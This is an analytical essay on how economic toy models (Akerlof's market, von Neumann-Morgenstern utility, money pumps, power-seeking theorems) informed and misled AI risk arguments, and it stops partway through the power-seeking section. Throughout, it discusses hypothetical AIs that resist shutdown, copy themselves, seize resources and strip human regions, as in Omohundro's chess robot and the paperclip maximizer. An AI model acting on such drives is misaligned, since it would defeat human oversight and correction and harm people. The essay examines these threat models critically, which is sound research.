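# How Economic Toy Models Shaped and Misled Arguments About AI Risk

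## What economic toy models are and why AI researchers borrowed them

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by pursuing ends their makers never intended. Arguments about it have relied on a few simplified models from economics and decision theory. One describes an agent that always chooses the option it expects to value most. Others describe developers racing to build a technology first, an employer who delegates work to someone with different interests, two parties who gain from trade even though one is better at everything, and an economy that grows faster as it gets larger. Some writers drew alarming conclusions from these models and others drew reassuring ones, but for many years neither group had a working system to check their conclusions against.

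Scientists call constructions of this sort toy models. The physicist Alan Guth, in the Los Angeles Times' *For Complex Concepts, a Model of Simplicity*, described a toy theory as one "known to be too simple to describe reality" that theorists nevertheless learn from. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) define a toy model more exactly, as one that refers to a real phenomenon, includes very few of its causes, and relies on strong idealisations. An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller knows is false but keeps because it makes the model tractable. It may leave something out, as when an astronomer works out the Earth's orbit while ignoring every other planet, or distort what remains, as when an economist assumes that people are perfectly rational.

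Using Newton's mechanics, an astronomer can add the other planets back to the orbit model and calculate how far off the simple answer was. Most economic models aren't backed by such a well-confirmed theory. Reutlinger and colleagues call models without one autonomous, and argue that some of these show only how a phenomenon could possibly come about. Nearly all the economic models in the AI debate are autonomous.

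### A used-car market in which nobody trades

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars is a good example of a toy model. In the model, sellers own all the cars. Each seller knows the quality of her own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Quality, measured in dollars, is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

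At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are then worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars leave the market. The average value to owners falls to $375, which makes a typical car worth $562.50 to a buyer, and still nobody buys. At a price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4. That is always less than *p*, so there is no trade at any price. (A price above the maximum quality is an even worse bargain.) If sellers are as ignorant as buyers, trade resumes, because the cars on offer are average cars, and buyers value an average car more than its owner does.

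People buy used cars, although Akerlof's model implies that they won't. Sugden (2000) points out in *Credible Worlds* that this result is too strong even for Akerlof's own purpose, which was to explain why nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones. Akerlof proved a theorem about an imaginary market, and deduction can't extend it to a real one. Sugden argues that the remaining step is an inductive leap, much like expecting Cleveland to have segregated housing because Baltimore and Philadelphia do.

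Robustness and credibility can make the leap safer. A result is robust if it survives changes to the model's assumptions. Akerlof assumed that traders do not mind risk, and Sugden can find no way in which the conclusion depends on that. It does depend on sellers knowing more than buyers. Sugden explains credibility by comparing a good model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but could have, given what readers know about people.

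That second support is weaker for AI than for cars. Readers have some basis for judging whether Akerlof's market could exist, because they have all seen markets. But nobody writing in 2005 had seen a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, so readers' sense of how one would behave came largely from the models themselves.

Economists have disagreed for decades about how unrealistic a model's assumptions can be. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. According to *Philosophy of Economics Rules* (Aydinonat, 2018), most economists found this reassuring, but a later exchange among philosophers and economists showed that it was much harder to defend than it had seemed. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik is stricter. In *Economics Rules* (2015), he writes that most assumptions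 may be false, but the critical ones must be close to the truth. In *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?* (2014), he compares a model to a laboratory experiment, because both isolate one cause and researchers need other evidence to argue that it works the same way outside.

### The vocabulary

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as tea over coffee. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A lottery, in this literature, is any option with an uncertain outcome, such as taking a new job. It is written as a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

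*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces economists' use of utility instead of money to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. He considered a game in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that people care about the utility of money, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility rises with the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is worth exactly $4.

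In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility. The words "as if" are easy to overlook, but they matter because the theorem describes a pattern of choices without specifying what produces it.

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It can still leave every player worse off than another set of choices would. Suppose two shops each earn $10,000 a month if neither advertises and $7,000 if both do, while a shop that advertises alone earns $12,000 and leaves its rival with $5,000. Each shop earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise, and each earns $3,000 a month less than if neither had.

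Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. A woman who lives in a flat she could let for $2,000 a month pays no rent, but living there still costs her $2,000 a month.

### Why economics

AI researchers hardly had to borrow this vocabulary because they already used much of it. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described the field's aim as building "a synthetic homo economicus, the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics". Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that economics and AI share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. Naudé quotes a bolder claim by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, that every task requiring intelligence can naturally be expressed as maximizing some expected utility.

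Parkes and Wellman were stating the field's aim of building perfectly rational agents, which is not enough to predict that successful AI systems will be perfectly rational. Naudé partly supports that prediction, suggesting that AI systems may resemble *homo economicus* more closely than people do, but adds the large qualification that machines also have finite computing power, so their rationality is bounded.

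The other reason researchers turned to economics was that they had no machine smarter than its makers to observe. In 2008, anyone who wanted to know how such a machine would behave could only reason from general principles, and economics supplied principles that seemed to apply to any agent, whatever it was made of. Even then, people disputed the choice. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* the economist Robin Hanson answered Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who had complained that Hanson's analyses contained "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted to open the boxes and ask what happens once someone starts altering the minds inside.

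The systems that eventually arrived were language models, which developers train rather than program with a utility function. In the first stage, pretraining, a program shows the model an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text by people who argue, plan and want things.

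Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some training on example conversations. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. Human raters score the responses, or a second model trained to predict the raters' judgements does, or an automatic check tests whether the repaired program runs. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

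Naudé treats the loss and reward functions of machine learning as equivalents of the economist's utility function. The comparison is mathematically reasonable, since training searches for weights that score well on these functions. But the functions are part of the training program, and no one can tell from reading them whether the finished model has stable preferences of its own, or whether those preferences match the score. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) draws a different analogy. Because of how developers train and design these models, the paper treats them as implicit models of human beings, "Homo silicus", which an economist can place in a scenario and observe. Pretraining makes this view plausible, but reinforcement learning lends support to the older view of the model as a utility maximizer, because it rewards success whether or not a person would have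 acted the same way.

### How a valid derivation misleads

These models can leave readers with a false belief in three ways, even when the derivation has no errors.

A model's conclusion may depend on a false assumption. A Cato Institute review of *Economics Rules* describes Rodrik's example, the effect of a minimum wage on jobs. In the textbook model, many employers compete for workers and each takes the going wage as given, so a higher legal minimum leads them to hire fewer people. If one employer dominates the town instead, she has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so she hires fewer people than she otherwise would. A legal minimum fixes the wage whether she hires or not, which removes her reason to hold back, and employment rises up to a point. The logic is sound in both cases, and the answer depends on whether employers can influence wages. Rodrik calls an assumption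 critical when making it more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has made a related criticism of economists' models of a world with AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

A result may also be compatible with anything that could happen. Cartwright, in *Economics as a Science*, quotes the philosopher Karl Popper on friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain practically everything in their fields. Popper thought this was a defect. Utility theory can be abused in the same way, because economists commonly infer preferences from choices. Whether a man gives away his savings or keeps them, an economist can say he did what he preferred. The claim that he maximizes his utility rules out nothing until someone states beforehand what he values. Sugden sees some of this in Akerlof,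 who counts markets that resemble his model as support for it, but also counts markets that don't, on the ground that guarantees and brand names must have developed there to solve the problem. In an interview carried by Stanford CIS, Rodrik answered the broader accusation that economists can build a model to show whatever they like. He said that a model at least shows the critical assumptions behind its conclusion. This helps only readers who go back and check the model.

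Many do not, and then the result circulates without its conditions. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces an account of this by the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others report that "Q shows that X", and soon X passes for a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic objects to the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic ones, and that X deserves a hearing until the data refute it. In banking, for example, DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, concluded that banks should fund themselves mostly with debt, assuming a world without taxes, deposit insurance, conflicts of interest inside the bank or other distortions. Those conditions appear in the abstract but not in the title. According to *Bank liquidity and equity* (2015), the law firm Davis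 Polk eagerly took up the result, an example of models being used to make policy recommendations without first being checked against reality.

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to Pfleiderer's proposal to screen out models with dubious assumptions before testing them. They would rather test the models rigorously. That is reasonable for models of banks, which have centuries of records. It didn't help anyone evaluating a model of superintelligence in 2008, because there was no data to test it against and they could only examine its assumptions.

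Readers can catch most of these faults by asking four questions: what goes into the model, what comes out, which assumption the result depends on, and whether that assumption holds for the systems, companies or markets in question. A careful reader can answer the first three by working through the model on paper. The fourth requires evidence, and even celebrated models can have little of it. Sugden points out that Akerlof's paper gives no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know significantly more about them than buyers do.

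## The expected utility maximizer as a picture of advanced AI

Readers took about a decade to ask those four questions about the expected utility maximizer. In the late 2000s a few writers began using it to predict how a superintelligence would behave. They argued that a trader can trick an agent with inconsistent preferences into paying and getting nothing in return, that a very capable AI would fix this weakness in itself, and that it would then behave as an expected utility maximizer. This coherence argument led them to a disturbing picture of a machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. The argument contains a real theorem and some insight into rational choice, but most of what makes the picture disturbing comes from assumptions that don't follow from the theorem.

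### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both. If both, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
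- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance *p* of Y (and otherwise Z), whatever Z is.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Independence requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing. Continuity rules out someone who prefers $10 to $5 but would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get the larger sum.

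If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. If they violate any axiom, there is no such function. The function comes from the agent's own choices. Suppose a woman would rather spend her holiday by the sea than in the hills, and in the hills than at home. We can set the utility of the sea at 1 and of home at 0. If she finds the hills for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the hills have a utility of 0.7. Suppose she then has to choose between a 50% chance of the hills and a 40% chance of the sea, with home as the alternative in both cases. By independence, a 50% chance of the hills is worth the same to her as a 50% × 70% = 35% chance of the sea, so she must choose the 40% chance of the sea.

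The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a compact way to write down preferences. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to determine every choice among them. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes the agent likes, so those numbers can be anything. In a world without chance, where the agent always knows what its actions will lead to, most of the axioms are irrelevant and little remains except transitivity. Shah thought it should seem very odd that anyone could conclude from transitivity that a machine would kill everyone.

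### The money pump

A forecast also needs a reason to think an AI would satisfy the axioms, and the usual reason is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 each time to swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it has. It now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

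Decision theorists call such an agent's strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy would have done better by the agent's own standards. Here, the agent could have refused every trade. Any consistent ranking of the three items would have protected it, and the argument gives no reason to favour one ranking over another. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the generalisation that people hoped to prove: if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy.

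Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, applies the same idea to independence, using a puzzle known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the preference for the certain million requires

*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m),

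and the preference for the 45% chance requires

0.5 × *u*($1m) < 0.45 × *u*($5m).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives *u*($1m) < 0.9 × *u*($5m), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both choices.

A trader can exploit someone with these preferences by using a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets whatever the switch selects, either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, leaving it there gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, and changing it gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to change it. If the coin lands tails, the $1 million becomes a sure thing again, and she pays another penny to change the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

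The coherence argument is most persuasive in Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with less money. Once no other way of spending the money would save more lives, his choices will fit a single price per life (leaving aside options too big for the budget), even if he has never thought of a price and would find the idea offensive. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't prove the administrator must want to save lives in the first place, a limit that applies to every coherence argument about AI.

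### From the theorem to a forecast

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design derived from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he extended the claim to sufficiently advanced AI "of any design".

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. He said that others can exploit such a system unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles. He argued that business rivals and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI that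 can inspect and rewrite its own code, however, will look for every possible weakness and have a reason to remove each one that is worth the effort to fix, so in the limit it becomes the rational agent of economics.

Omohundro illustrated the consequences with a chess-playing robot. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because more computing power means better chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that it would also protect its utility function, resisting any attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. An AI might accept a change to its utility function in some cases. It might adopt a desire for revenge, even if acting on it would hurt its other goals, and tell others about it to deter attacks. A very poor AI might let a marketer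 pay it to start promoting his products. Outside such exceptions, Omohundro expected the robot to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. The broader claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival, is now called instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very smart people kept disputing the argument about the off switch, while his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

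The nephew was right about that robot, but utility theory had little to do with it. Any agent that wants to play more chess has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not its preferences are transitive. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system already included wanting things. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and they don't try to stop anyone from closing them. An ordinary chess program can be superb at reaching a goal on the board without having goals elsewhere, because it searches through legal moves, and that search doesn't include the computer it runs on, the off switch or the rest of the world.

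Yudkowsky's version is more cautious than its reputation. He described his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that theorems ought to exist, not as theorems themselves. He accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that a very advanced AI might still look coherent to people because they would be unlikely to spot mistakes it had missed. He concluded that expected utility was the obvious guess about such a machine, "by default and barring special cases". Shah complained that many readers of this and similar work came away believing something much stronger, that mathematics alone shows a superintelligence will relentlessly pursue a goal.

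The paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, is the standard example of a dangerous utility maximizer. It is an AI whose utility depends only on the number of paperclips in existence. At first it may simply run a factory well. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it can make more paperclips by improving its own software and acquiring more metal and electricity. It stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Even without any hostility toward people, it has reason to use them and their farmland as material, because its utility function gives no weight to their loss.

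Asking for a limited number of paperclips doesn't obviously help. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is the probability that there are at least a million. After making them, it may be 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, and it can still raise that figure by making spares, buying better sensors and guarding the warehouse. A maximizer will accept any improvement, however slight, if it doesn't have to give up anything it values.

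Bostrom paired the example with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could in principle accompany almost any level of intelligence. He added that this does not make any particular goal easy to give to a machine. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a superintelligence to find paperclips too silly to care about, but it doesn't show that an AI with such a goal is likely. The story assumes an AI whose utility function covers paperclips everywhere and forever, never changes and includes nothing else. The four axioms imply none of these properties. An agent can satisfy the axioms if it values both paperclips and poetry, or if it wants someone to switch it off at noon.

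### Every behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 Shah took this gap as far as it would go, with an argument that others had made before him. Write a history as a sequence of observations and actions,

*h* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

A policy π is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. For any policy π, define a utility function over histories:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π picks at that point, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

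For any policy π, there is a utility function that equals 1 if the agent always follows π and 0 if it ever departs from it. Following π guarantees a utility of 1 whatever the agent's surroundings do, so π maximizes expected utility under this function. Every policy therefore maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. No trader can exploit it, and it does nothing to save itself if it is about to break down. Another of his agents always takes the option labeled "A". Both count as expected utility maximizers, but neither is goal-directed in the sense of reliably acting to bring about some outcome across many circumstances.

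The same move can make the victim of a money pump count as rational. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, as people often do. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) notes that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited by the airline. The prediction that an AI will maximize expected utility is therefore compatible with any behavior, which is the fault Popper found in theories that explain everything.

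Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that AI is safe. He objected only to deriving that prediction from a theorem. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

One way to restore the connection is to forbid contrived utility functions. Suppose utility can depend only on the state of the world at one moment, with no record of how it got that way. If the agent in the money pump started with $100, it ends with A and $97 when it could have had A and $100. If it values money at all, its trades don't maximize any utility function over states, so coherence now rules out some behavior. The agent has to value money because a function that gives every state the same number would still permit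 anything. The bacterium *E. coli* has to find food without wasting energy, so a coherence theorem about food and energy would yield predictions about how it swims that an experiment could disprove.

Shah accepted that the theorems have content once someone specifies what the system values and which resources are scarce. But he saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots of the world. People also care whether an election was fair and whether a friend kept a promise, and a snapshot taken afterwards may show neither.

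Training might give us a reason to expect today's systems to care about outcomes. Reinforcement learning that scores an AI on results will penalise strategies that go in circles, so it should remove a preference for one peculiar history over all others. This is probably the best argument available, but it depends on how developers train AI, and Shah's point was that such an argument is needed.

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, objected that Shah had answered a question about logic when the interesting one was about probability, since coherence can make some behaviours much more likely without making others impossible. She also argued that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagined two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the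 sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to move once the argument is over.

Her more realistic case is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the assistant really prefers better memberships and more money, and was just inconsistent in weighing one against the other, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and a rival assistant without it has an advantage.

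Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at ten blue balls on some occasions and fifteen on others will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is unlikely to start caring strongly about one exact sequence of trades. It will want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them.

She did not claim that this force is strong. Humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she wrote that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother with it, sees the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. She acknowledged that the force may often be too weak to matter.

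Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Grace that her claim was more unclear than false. If preferences are whatever explains an agent's behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. If they are something inside the agent, someone has to say what, and Ngo thought nobody knew enough about minds to do so. He compared expected utility to the health points in a video game, which a character loses when hurt and dies without. Health points have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem showing that doctors should sort emergency patients by something like health points would be a big advance. Ngo agreed that it would help with sorting patients, but he still thought it would mislead anyone trying to work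 out how a liver or an AI functions.

Grace and Shah disagreed less than their titles suggested. In the comments, they separated the step from being intelligent to having weak goals from the step from having weak goals to pursuing them strongly. Shah had attacked the first step, while Grace was mainly defending the second and suspected that a system with no goals at all would face no force toward goal-directed behavior. Ngo's objection still applies to the second step, because measuring the strength of that force in a real system requires some way to identify the system's preferences. Researchers have since tried to identify the preferences of language models.

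### Preferences with gaps

Shah's objection does not challenge the money pump argument itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the argument fails to establish the axioms, beginning with completeness.

There are two ways to have no preference between two options, and completeness allows only indifference. Suppose a musician can't decide between a teaching job and a place in an orchestra. If she is indifferent, any small bonus should settle it, just as one more dollar would settle a choice between two pots of $10. More likely, an extra $500 a year for teaching would leave her as torn as before, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. She still has to do something, and this can make completeness look too obvious to need an argument.

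The musician prefers the teaching job with the extra $500 (A+) to the same job without it (A), but has no preference between the orchestra (B) and either of them. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A+ while giving A+ a higher number than A.

Suppose she has A+, and someone offers to swap it for B. Her preferences allow her to accept. They also allow her to accept if someone then offers to swap B for A. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A instead of A+, and has lost $500 a year for nothing.

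Unlike the agent with circular preferences, she could have followed her preferences without making these trades. Thornley proposes a rule against taking any option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has traded A+ for B, she can't accept A, because A is worse than A+, so she stays in the orchestra. If she had refused the first swap, she would still have A+. Either way she avoids the sure loss, and refusing A doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards, because she never preferred it to B.

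Thornley shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can keep X, or give it up and then choose between Y and Z. The rule would make her choose against her preferences only if Y were worse than X, and therefore forbidden, and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, and kept X.

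Thornley then argued that none of the results people cite as coherence theorems proves what the AI argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker profits from someone whose probabilities don't add up, constrain beliefs but not preferences. Yudkowsky had named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. It does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Even the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his careful 2022 book on money pumps, assumes completeness when he argues for the other axioms.

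Bales finds a gap elsewhere. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour, though he doesn't defend the point at length. His view has some plausibility, since anyone who watched the musician take B and refuse A would assume that she ranked B above A. Over many separate occasions, however, her choices might reveal her preferences. She might sometimes keep A+ when offered B, sometimes trade A+ for B, and sometimes keep A when offered B. No single ranking fits all three choices if she also prefers A+ to A.

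Bales thinks nobody has supported the continuity axiom with a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because each penny buys a little safety. An AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would behave this way. Bales doesn't think the lack of a money pump ruins the model, because a modeller can assume continuity as an idealisation.

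He is more doubtful that advanced AI will avoid exploitation at all. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit them or because voting has other benefits. A money pump works only if the trader knows about the inconsistent preferences and can offer the right swaps. Most exploitation in real life relies on lies, threats or better information, and having a consistent utility function doesn't protect against those.

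Making an AI fully consistent is also impractical, because checking every choice against every other takes too much computation. Developers could put the same effort into teaching the AI to understand the stock market, where it might lose far more money than it would through inconsistency. An AI with circular preferences doesn't necessarily gain by building a consistent successor, either. If it prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse. Bales concludes that training and competition will probably push AI towards expected utility maximization, mainly in common situations and in those where someone is likely to exploit it, but he doesn't expect them to make it perfectly consistent.

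### Which premises would turn coherence into a prediction

Coherence arguments can still help predict what an agent with goals will do as it becomes more capable, but predicting dangerous behavior from them requires several additional facts about the agent.

An AI system must have something that works like preferences to be an expected utility maximizer. Omohundro inferred that it would from his definition of intelligence, but a system could answer hard questions well without preferences. Shah gives the example of expert systems, which reason from a store of specialist knowledge, and doubts that they would care about anything even if they became superintelligent.

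Its preferences must also be about the world, not only about a chessboard or its own next action. Developers may create such preferences when they train a system by its results. But these may not be the preferences they intended, or may cover only the kind of task the system saw in training.

The scope of an agent's goal matters as much. Bales describes a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with that function has a use for almost any resource and a strong reason to survive. An agent whose goal is only to win this afternoon's game has much less use for resources and much less reason to survive. It might still acquire more computing power before the game ends, but it has no reason to prepare for the next century. Formal work on power-seeking tries to establish how many goals give an agent reasons to gather resources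 and survive.

Finally, the agent must have goals that conflict with people's goals and be capable enough to achieve them. The paperclip story assumes both. An AI could satisfy every axiom while sharing its users' goals, and a weak AI with terrible goals could be easy to stop.

None of these premises comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and each depends partly on evidence about how people build AI. Bales suggests that someone who knew all this about a system might learn little more from its utility function. It may be enough to know which goals the system pursues and whether it pursues them competently.

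## Models that predict power-seeking

Instrumental convergence seems to let forecasters predict how an advanced AI will behave without knowing its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for it informally, and later researchers proved theorems to support it. But the theorems describe agents that act perfectly, and the best-known one treats every way of assigning rewards as equally likely. Applying them to real AI systems requires further assumptions about training.

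### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources, such as energy, matter or machines, among the regions and acts in each one. Having more resources never removes any of the agent's possible actions and may add new ones. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and always follows the strategy with the highest total.

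Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when an agent will take resources from a region where people live, even if it is indifferent to that region, meaning that every state of the region has the same utility. Their argument uses what they call a cheap lunch, a course of action that preserves whatever resources the agent puts in and at some point yields more, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the human region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The agent could improve on any strategy that leaves the region alone, because extraction gives it useful resources without changing anything it cares about in the region.

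Mild concern for the region doesn't change the result. If the worst outcome there would lower the agent's utility by 5 units, the agent still takes the resources when using them elsewhere would add more than 5.

The example is a universe made of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to release one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the human region contains a 1 and a 0, and the agent cares only about another region, which contains two 0s. It burns both human bits and uses the energy to make two 1s. If it also cared about the human region, it would still interfere, either turning the 0s there into 1s or burning bits for energy to make 1s elsewhere. It would leave at most one 0, even if the inhabitants strongly preferred 0s.

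Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for answering people who didn't, such as Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In the model, even an agent that can mine the asteroids will strip the Earth too, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. The agent may trade instead, but only while it gains more by trading than by taking.

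The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this is plausible and not especially new. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The harder question is why anyone would build a machine that regards people the same way. The weight on the human region in the bit universe is just a number, and Thorstad points out that the machine's designers could set it high.

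He is right about indifference, but a high weight wouldn't solve the problem in the bit universe. The agent would fill the region with 1s whether or not people wanted them. The designers have to get the agent to value the region highly and to value the right things about it, and the theorems don't show how hard that is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that their model may reveal little about which strategies a limited algorithm would find.

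### Three end states against one

The best-known theorem on power-seeking comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a machine learning conference in 2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. Rohin Shah, a co-author, had objected to deriving goals from coherence. The researchers assumed that an agent has a goal and asked what we could expect it to do without knowing what that goal was.

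Imagine a machine with two buttons. The left button switches it off permanently. The right button takes it to a junction, where it can choose one of three other permanent end states. Each of the four end states, including being off, gives a fixed reward at every step, and the machine discounts future rewards so little that only the end state's reward affects which button is optimal. We know only that the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each end state is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are behind the right button, so pressing it is optimal with probability 3/4.
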